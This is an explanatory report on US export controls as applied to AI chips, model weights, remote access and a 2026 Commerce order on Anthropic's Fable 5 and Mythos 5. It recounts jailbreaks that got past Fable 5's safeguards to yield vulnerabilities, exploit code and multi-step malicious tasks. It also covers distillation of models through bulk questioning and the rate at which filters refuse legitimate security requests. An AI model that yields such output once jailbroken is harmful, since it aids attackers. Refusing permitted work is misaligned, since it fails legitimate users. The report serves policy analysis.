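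BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its annual report. It did 54 before granting a licence and 1,786 after shipment. BIS export control officers stationed at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 1,620. According to a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, these officers did just over 1,400 the year before, and only 11 of them were abroad as of 2025. If there were 11 throughout fiscal year 2025, each averaged about 147 checks, or nearly three a week, often across several countries.

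Post-shipment checks cover very few exports to China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, against 1,786,369 exports, or about one check for every 10,300 exports. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BIS because the total includes huge numbers of goods that nobody needs to inspect, but the audit's findings about the checks BIS had already selected are more damaging.

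Of 642 checks that BIS selected in China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in its case system. Officials had never carried out 23 of them, covering $1.75 million of goods. They had not processed the other 76 on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS had not added the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks to its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case system couldn't send reminders. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations.

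An earlier audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officials rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. These figures can't be used to estimate how common diversion is, because BIS chooses suspicious shipments to check and its specialists selected them inconsistently. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. The specialists also relied heavily on spreadsheets and manual searches through millions of shipping records.

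More staff would help. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

Switzerland runs a smaller programme for arms. It began requiring some foreign buyers to accept inspections after a Swiss-made hand grenade turned up in Syria in 2012. The grenade came from a consignment sold to the United Arab Emirates, which had passed some of it to Jordan. In 2018 Swiss inspectors visited Lebanon to check 40 rifles and submachine guns delivered two years earlier, and could account for only nine. Switzerland then stopped approving arms exports to Lebanon. The result was clear because guns have serial numbers, and a buyer can't show an inspector a gun it no longer has.

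An inspector can't detect a change of software from a serial number. The inspector could match all fifty of the logistics firm's robots by serial number and watch them unload lorries, and the firm could still reinstall the shell-handling program that evening.

### AI chips

AI chips are the largest current test of these checks. They are small, valuable and easy to resell, and a buyer in one country can pass them to a company in another. All estimates of how many chips are smuggled are uncertain because these sales go unreported.

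In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Its researchers worked largely from reported cases and had to assume how much smuggling went unreported. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. The newspaper's figure is better evidence of the minimum than of the total.

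Criminal cases give firmer evidence about particular networks. Prosecutors in Texas announced in December 2025 that a businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. The defendants used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

A much larger case is still unproven. BIS reports that prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send China $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, an American company, through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. One defendant was a co-founder and director of the company. Prosecutors also allege that the group used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If so, inspectors could have counted the right number of boxes without detecting the diversion.

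The charges give a rough check on the think tank's estimate. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000, then $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers, containing some 67,000 chips. A single network of that size would make the lowest estimates of smuggling look implausible, although the charges don't cover exactly the same period and a court has yet to test them.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports that an associate of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed. Some of the chips "may have been sent to China". The affair became public shortly before BIS issued its November 2026 rule on chips and data centres. Huang stepped down days before the rule, after reports about his personal conduct.

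The resignation and the rule are established facts, but Megaspeed's alleged diversion of chips is not, and the resignation is not evidence for it. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no sign of Megaspeed diverting chips. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but BIS could have had good reason to act on diversion without the scandal. The rule also extended licensing to five countries where officials saw a high risk of diversion.

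### Devices that detect a move

Japanese makers of advanced machine tools build part of the inspection into the product by fitting relocation detectors, which lock a machine if someone moves it. The owner must then contact the manufacturer, which can check the new location before unlocking the machine. The detectors help against a buyer who secretly resells a machine to a weapons factory. They would not have stopped the Leningrad sale, because the machines stayed where Toshiba had installed them and the manufacturer was part of the deception. They also don't detect a new program on a machine that hasn't moved.

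A chip can offer evidence of its location without a motion sensor. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is:

distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets the signed reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 km away. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer without extracting the key. Real networks also add delays, so a chip can seem further away than it is even when nobody has deliberately delayed its reply. Officials would need several servers near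 the places where buyers are supposed to keep their chips.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional location-checking software. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory for advanced chips that need an export licence. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement and would make exporters report chips that had been moved or tampered with.

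Supporters see location checks as a way to watch far more chips than 11 officers could visit. Critics worry that a compulsory tracking function would give hackers a way in and drive foreign customers to other suppliers. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and the company denied that its chips had any back doors. The strength of the critics' objection depends largely on the design, because a function that only checks location need not let anyone switch a chip off.

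A location check can't identify who is using a chip. A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre could be training a model for a customer in China, and its replies to the server that checks its location would look the same as they would for any other customer.

### Inspecting a file

An inspector at the Baltic shipyard would have had a fairly easy job, because the machines weighed more than 100 tonnes each, stood in the wrong kind of factory and visibly moved in ways that a two-axis machine can't. Model weights are much harder to inspect. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

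Suppose BIS licensed the export of an AI model to a foreign hospital, on condition that the hospital kept only one copy and did not fine-tune it. An inspector could calculate the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one number. A match with the hash of the exported file would prove that the hospital still had an unaltered copy. It would not show that this was the only copy, or that the hospital was using it. The staff could keep the original for inspections and run a fine-tuned version on another machine, or could have sent a copy to the army years earlier.

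If the hash did not match, the inspector would know only that the file had changed. Converting it to a different number format would change the hash, and so would training the model to design weapons. The inspector could test the altered model's behaviour, but would have to guess which abilities to test for and trust the hospital to present the version it normally used.

Inspecting the hospital's computers would be more promising. Training and running a large model takes suitable chips, electricity and time, and tamper-resistant logs could record which files the chips had loaded. But inspections would cover only the computers the inspector knew about. Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so the inspector would not find anything missing, as they would if someone had removed a machine tool from a factory.

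### Access without a copy

A developer can avoid much of this problem by keeping the weights and letting approved customers use the model over a network. In a vetted-access programme, the customer proves its identity and describes its work. If the developer approves, it relaxes some safeguards for that customer, watches for misuse and can end access immediately. OpenAI started such a programme for computer-security work in February 2026, and Anthropic has offered Mythos 5 to approved organisations.

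The application resembles an end-use certificate, and the monitoring serves the same purpose as a post-shipment visit. The developer can see each request as it arrives and controls every update, whereas an export control officer visits a buyer's premises perhaps once.

A developer that observes a customer's requests can't always tell their purpose. A company checking its own software for security holes may ask the same questions as an intruder, and an approved employee could share an account or pass answers to someone else. The developer can investigate a suspicious pattern, but it can't control what happens to an answer after the customer copies it.

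This monitoring reduces customers' privacy. A security team's requests may describe unfixed holes in a bank's systems, and a hospital's may contain patient records. If the developer stores these requests, thieves have a reason to steal them, and a court or government might demand them. Foreign ministries and defence companies may refuse to let an American firm read their work. Automatic screening and short storage periods reduce the exposure, but they leave investigators with less evidence when misuse comes to light months later.

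Filters also block legitimate requests. Suppose a developer receives a million requests about computer security, 200 of them from criminals. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of the criminal requests and 1 per cent of the others would stop 190 criminal requests and 9,998 legitimate ones. If approved customers sent four-fifths of the legitimate requests and the developer lifted the filter for them, it would block about 2,000 legitimate requests instead.

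The remaining refusals would affect people outside the programme, such as students, freelance researchers and small companies without a compliance department. Many of them do useful security work, but a developer may find a lone researcher abroad much harder to vet than a large bank. The developer could approve more of these applicants with less evidence, but it would then rely mostly on what they wrote in their applications.

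## Deemed exports and remote access

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers may still have to comply with export law, partly because the deemed-export rule can apply to its foreign staff. BIS long held that most access over a network, including renting computing power, was not an export, but the government began to move away from that position in 2026.

### Exports inside the United States

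Under section 734.13 of the EAR, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has made a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same material to that country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not an American citizen, lawful permanent resident, refugee or person with asylum.

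Suppose the robot company in Texas hires an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen. If the company shows her the source code for a listed controller, that counts as an export to Canada. If she had only studied in Canada on a temporary visa, it would count as an export to Iran. Once she has an American green card, the rule no longer applies to her.

The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, so letting a foreign technician operate the finished controller isn't a deemed export. Source code shows a programmer how the controller works and how to change it, while object code mostly lets someone use it. The exemption applies only inside the country, so emailing the same object code to Iran is still an ordinary export.

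### What counts as a release

Under BIS's definition, as revised in 2016, a "release" occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange such material in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes BIS's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. "Potential access" is not a release either, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology.

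An employee who has the password to a folder of drawings but never opens it has not received the drawings, just as a visitor who walks past a machine tool probably learns nothing about how to build one. This makes shared computer networks much easier to run. But if BIS asks questions, the company will want access logs showing that the employee never opened the folder.

Under the 2016 rule, sending or storing technology abroad is also not an export if the owner encrypts it end to end to a specified standard and doesn't deliberately store it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. Anyone who passes on the key, knowing that this will lead to a release, needs the same authorisation as for the release itself. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of controlled weights in a Dutch data centre, but it would have to decrypt them to run the model there, and would then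 probably lose the exemption.

The word "reveal" suits drawings better than weights. An engineer can learn from a blueprint, but nobody learns much from reading billions of numbers. On a strict reading, someone could therefore copy a model's weights without a release, even though the copy is nearly all they need to run the model. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release. It cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who regards the weights as the technology itself. Treating access as a release seems the better reading, because otherwise the law would control a page of notes about training the model more strictly than the trained model.

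### Universities and companies

BIS seldom refuses a deemed-export licence, at least on older figures. GAO reported in 2002 that the Commerce Department had approved 822 applications in fiscal year 2001 and rejected three. About 72 per cent of the approvals let people from countries of concern work with advanced computing, electronics, telecommunications or information-security technology. With so few refusals, the licences mainly imposed conditions on what the employee could see, and GAO found that the department did not regularly check whether employers complied with them.

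Universities need fewer licences than their numbers of foreign students might suggest, because the EAR don't cover ordinary teaching or most research that scholars are free to publish. Research can lose this exclusion when a sponsor restricts publication. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with technical data from an Air Force project on drones. In 2009 a court sentenced him to four years in prison. His case fell under the State Department's separate rules for weapons, but the EAR can also apply when someone shares restricted information with foreigners on an American campus.

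The licence is free, but companies face delays and have to keep certain files away from certain colleagues. Since 2011, employers sponsoring several kinds of skilled-worker visa have had to certify whether the new employee will need an export licence. Companies can face penalties for restricting access too little or too much. In 2014 Intevac, a Californian equipment maker, agreed to pay $115,000 over charges that included releasing controlled drawings to a Russian employee. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks discriminated against non-citizens, including permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule doesn't cover.

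Officials have argued for decades about how to decide which country a person belongs to. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended using country of birth, because an Iranian who acquires a Canadian passport may still have ties to Iran. BIS asked for comments on the idea, met strong opposition from universities and companies, and dropped it in 2006. The following year an advisory committee suggested a fuller assessment that also considered where people had lived and what they had done.

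There is a practical case for using nationality, since an employer can check a passport in a minute and some governments pressure citizens abroad through their relatives at home. But nationality doesn't reliably predict whether a particular engineer will pass on secrets, and the rule doesn't cover an American citizen who is in debt or holds a grudge. The committee's approach would be fairer to individuals, but only if someone could carry it out well. Most employers are not competent to judge loyalty, and the General Motors case suggests that some would break discrimination law in trying.

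### Staff at an AI laboratory

No American control-list entry now covers model weights, so an AI laboratory wouldn't normally need a licence to show them to a foreign employee. BIS can still require one by letter. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models treated access as a release and at first applied to the company's own foreign staff. To see how the ordinary rule would work, suppose a future entry lists a laboratory's weights as technology and the laboratory employs three Chinese citizens.

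A Chinese national who maintains a laboratory's servers and has permission to copy the model weights has only potential access until she uses that permission. If she copies the weights to a machine she controls, the laboratory has probably made a deemed export to China. The laboratory could avoid this by requiring a second employee to approve every copy, which it might want to do anyway to prevent theft.

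Another tests the model by typing questions into a chat window like the one customers use. She sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. She is in a similar position to the technician who runs a compiled program, and under BIS's 2016 explanation her access is hard to classify as a release.

The third fine-tunes the model, and what he can see depends on his tools. If he uploads examples to an internal service that returns a modified model on the same servers, he has changed the model without seeing the weights. If he writes the training program and runs it directly on the laboratory's chips, he probably handles both the weights and the source code. He will also learn which data and settings work best, and that knowledge, which he keeps when he leaves the laboratory, could itself be technology for developing the model.

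A laboratory can't release to a foreign researcher what he already knows. If he invented the training method, only sharing his colleagues' additions with him would be a release. In a team that exchanges ideas daily, a compliance officer would struggle to separate what he already knew from what he learned from them. The laboratory could realistically restrict who may copy files, but it would have to break up the team to restrict what its researchers learn from one another.

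### The cloud computing opinions

BIS set out its position on remote access in three advisory opinions. Companies have widely relied on them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2009 BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR. In 2011 it found that a provider didn't need deemed-export licences for its own foreign administrators merely because customers had stored controlled technology on its machines. In 2014 it reaffirmed the 2009 position.

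BIS took a similar view of hosted software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could let foreigners use commercial or dual-use software on an American server without making an export, provided that they could not download the software and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

The opinions made sense when the main worry was that a buyer would take a program apart or resell it. They work less well for products that get their abilities from a remote server. Suppose the AI model for the fifty warehouse robots runs on the seller's computers in Texas and sends the robots only movement commands. If the seller improves the model so that the robots can follow a vehicle across rough ground, it has given them a new ability without sending software abroad. Under the opinions, there may be no export for BIS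 to license, although delivering the same improvement as a download would clearly be one. The catch-all clauses could still apply if the robots' use changed to a forbidden one.

Chinese companies had a more immediate reason to value the opinions, because those that couldn't buy advanced American chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, sold Chinese customers this kind of access. If Megaspeed only rented out chips it had bought lawfully, it may not have broken the rules of the time.

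### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS explicit authority over remote access. The *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

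This definition applies to any item under American export jurisdiction, which could include a hosted model as well as a chip. It also doesn't require the user to be abroad, so it could cover a Chinese student in Boston using a server in Virginia. Access can count even if it resulted from negligence, although the bill leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but wouldn't need their approval.

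The House of Representatives passed the bill (H.R. 2683) on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) notes that it authorises no new funding. A bipartisan group of four senators had already introduced a companion bill, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, lists the House bill as being with the Senate Banking Committee.

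Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency arguably already has, to protect it from lawsuits. A bill that has passed one chamber also doesn't settle what a 2018 law means.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS has meanwhile restricted remote access to chips without waiting for the Senate. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) made some chip licences for China conditional on the buyer screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November goes much further. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says that the National Security Council and the Treasury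 Department directed the work and wrote the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

The rule requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the person doing so knows that they will go into a data centre supplying significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS considers applications case by case. The rule controls the movement or changed use of chips and doesn't declare that renting them out is an export, so BIS can leave much of its old position on cloud computing in place. This design also makes it less clear how the rule would apply to chips that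 never leave the United States.

The test is based on the company using the data centre, whereas the deemed-export rule is based on the individual. A Chinese citizen working for a French company can therefore use the data centre freely, but computing power used by a French engineer at the Paris subsidiary of a Chinese company counts towards the limit. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate customers' direct and indirect ownership, which is harder than checking a billing address but easier than guessing a customer's plans.

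An operator can't avoid the limit of 12,000,000 (about 758 H100s) by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together data centres that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Three such sites supplying 300 H100s each would reach a total of 14,248,800 (900 × 15,832), although each supplies only 4,749,600. The rule also applies no matter how small a share of a foreign-made server's value comes from American chips.

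This threshold is a serious obstacle to training the largest models, but it hardly affects fine-tuning. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A customer that rented 750 H100s, just under the limit, and achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers would get about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and finish in less than half an hour. A Chinese company that already had a capable open-weight model could fine-tune it for military use without approaching the threshold.

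The rule's treatment of existing arrangements is disputed. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, and companies that relied on the advisory opinions have reason to contest them. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### Recommender systems on the same chips

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says these functions don't pose the same threat to national security. That is plausible, since a system that recommends products is not much use for designing a weapon. Without the exemption, BIS would also have to review a great deal of ordinary business, because Chinese retailers and social media companies serve huge numbers of customers outside China.

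But the exemption depends on the work the chips do, and the customer can change that work quickly. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to recommend products. Demand falls at night, so its engineers use 1,000 idle chips to train a language model until morning. Even if the recommender doesn't count towards the limit, the language model uses a total processing performance of 15,832,000. The data centre now needs a licence, although its customer, contract and chips haven't changed and its invoice may look the same.

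The operator can't tell a recommender from a language model by counting chips, but it could look at how the chips are used. Use tends to rise and fall over the day when a recommender is answering shoppers' requests, whereas a large training run keeps many chips busy and exchanging data for weeks. These patterns are a useful warning but not proof, because companies also train recommenders. The two kinds of model have also become more alike. In 2024 researchers at Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters built on much the same principles as a language model. A shopping assistant that discusses products with customers may be both a recommender and a language model.

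Some customers have a legitimate need to run both recommender systems and large language models. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, develops both. An operator serving such a company would have to know what each group of chips was doing, not just that the company ran a popular app.

BIS was stricter with dormant encryption in routers, which it required to stay locked unless opened with a key made for that customer or unit. No comparable lock prevents the retailer from loading a different program onto its rented chips. Unlike the seller of a router, however, the operator still holds the equipment and can cut the customer off. It could reserve certain machines for recommenders, install the software itself, and log what each machine loads. A customer would have to accept more supervision in return for the exemption, and might worry about exposing its data and methods. If the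 operator relied only on the customer's written promise, the exemption would be as weak as any other end-use certificate.

### Distillation and the object-code reply

The November rule is about computing power, but a foreign customer who sends questions to an American company's model gets access to the model itself. The argument for calling this an export relies mainly on distillation, in which a developer asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities without anyone copying the original's weights.

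Distillation can transfer difficult skills. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters compared with R1's 671 billion, then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on a demanding American mathematics examination. Distilling another company's model would be harder, because DeepSeek could see all of R1's written reasoning, which many companies hide from their customers. But Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models through systematic questioning.

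Harvard Law Review predicts that the Commerce Department will argue that access to a model has the same effect as release if it lets a customer reproduce much of what is valuable about the model. It replies with the rule on object code. The EAR don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it, slowly and with difficulty, to something like the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every answer from a model a release.

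The reply is good, but the comparison with object code helps less when the user is abroad, because BIS excluded object code expressly and only from the deemed-export rule. The reply also depends on extraction being laborious, and distillation may become much easier than reverse engineering.

A better reason to resist the government's argument is that it would cover too much. A foreign engineer could film a robot at work and train another robot to imitate it, but few people would say the manufacturer had released its source code by letting her watch. The number of questions also matters, because ten answers reveal almost nothing about a model, while 800,000 may be enough to train a useful imitation. A rule against collecting answers in bulk would address distillation directly, whereas a rule that treats all access as release also covers someone who asks ten questions. Chinese officials have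 drafted rules that likewise distinguish using a model as a service from deploying it locally.

Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which an individual answer could count as technology. If a hosted model gives a user in Brazil the information required to make a listed machine tool, the developer has sent that information abroad, whether or not it has also released the weights. This theory fits the existing definitions better, but it gives the government no obvious basis for controlling a whole model in advance. The Harvard Law Review points out that answers the model hasn't yet produced look like potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. The developer would have to find the few controlled answers among millions, and would often need to know the user's location or nationality to tell whether sending one required a licence.

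## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated the use of a hosted AI model as an export for the first time. It told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, although customers never received the models' weights. It withdrew the requirement eighteen days later, after Anthropic had added a filter and promised to work more closely with the government.

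### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Its launch announcement described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) passed questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as apparent attempts at distillation, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters on Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

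Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters removed and the cybersecurity filters still on. It could make this third product from the same weights by changing which filters were used.

Before the launch, Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one. The same day, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of test attackers, said the team had got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). After two more days, the team could sometimes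 get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

### From shutdown to withdrawal

On Friday 12 June, officials contacted Anthropic about a different jailbreak, which researchers at Amazon had reported. The officials tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS normally uses such letters to stop particular sales to particular customers. This one required Anthropic to get a licence to export or release the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

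Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian on a work visa, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

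In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

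The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. For four days, a foreign employee of Anthropic therefore needed a licence to use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, although both ran on the same weights and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. This makes some sense if officials were judging the safeguards and the users together. Mythos 5 could do more harm in the wrong hands, but only approved organisations could get it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

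Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach forbidden users. Fable 5 was back online the next day. Anthropic kept coordinating with the government before offering Mythos 5 to more partners, so some customers were still waiting on officials even though export law no longer required a licence.

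### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called the Treasury Secretary and other officials about it. Amazon would not discuss the details.

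David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials said the jailbreak unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In his letter, Lutnick also expressed fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

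An official gave Axios another reason: the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. This argument for delay could hold even if Fable 5's filters were very good.

Anthropic disputed most of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything, and that officials, without giving any details, had first asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

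Anthropic later tested other models on the same problems. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could also reproduce the code that exploited the flaw.

Anthropic's comparison is a good reply to part of the government's case, because keeping Fable 5 from foreigners achieves little if a Chinese model can do the same work. But it covers only what Amazon's researchers got the model to do, and officials were also worried about what else a jailbreak might unlock. The British findings are better evidence for that worry, because the institute's team had got the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row. Those findings had been public for three days before the letter, however, and nobody has shown that they prompted it. A person close to Anthropic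 told Reuters that the American government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy.

### The new classifier and Anthropic's commitments

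Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable 5. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The figure applies to one technique and does not measure how Fable 5 would respond to a new one. Even for that technique, 99 per cent is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic keeps users' requests for 30 days to look for suspicious patterns, so it should notice a hundred failures in a row fairly easily.

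The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, but Anthropic has not said how many more. Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, so programmers who make these harmless requests get a weaker answer rather than none.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the finding is awkward for Lutnick, because the old safeguards were in place when he sent the first letter.

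Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. Before the broad release of any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to test the model and its safeguards. When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will tell the government quickly and share the new safeguards for testing. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research. It will also work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the industry. Most of these commitments concern future models, which suggests that officials were negotiating for more than a fix to a single faulty filter.

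### Suspicions about the government's motives

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. CEPA, a Washington think tank, objected that officials had used a legal mechanism designed for foreign adversaries against a company already in litigation with the administration.

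Judges have disagreed about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September, a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Both rulings concern the Pentagon's decision and do not settle what the Commerce Department's motives were.

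There is also evidence of a wider security concern. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Although this was a request and not an order like Anthropic's, officials were evidently worried about more than one company. They also lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, which would be odd if their main aim had been to punish it. The earlier quarrel may still have mattered, since officials complained of a lack of trust and might have negotiated for longer with a company they got on with.

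### Military intelligence and every foreign person

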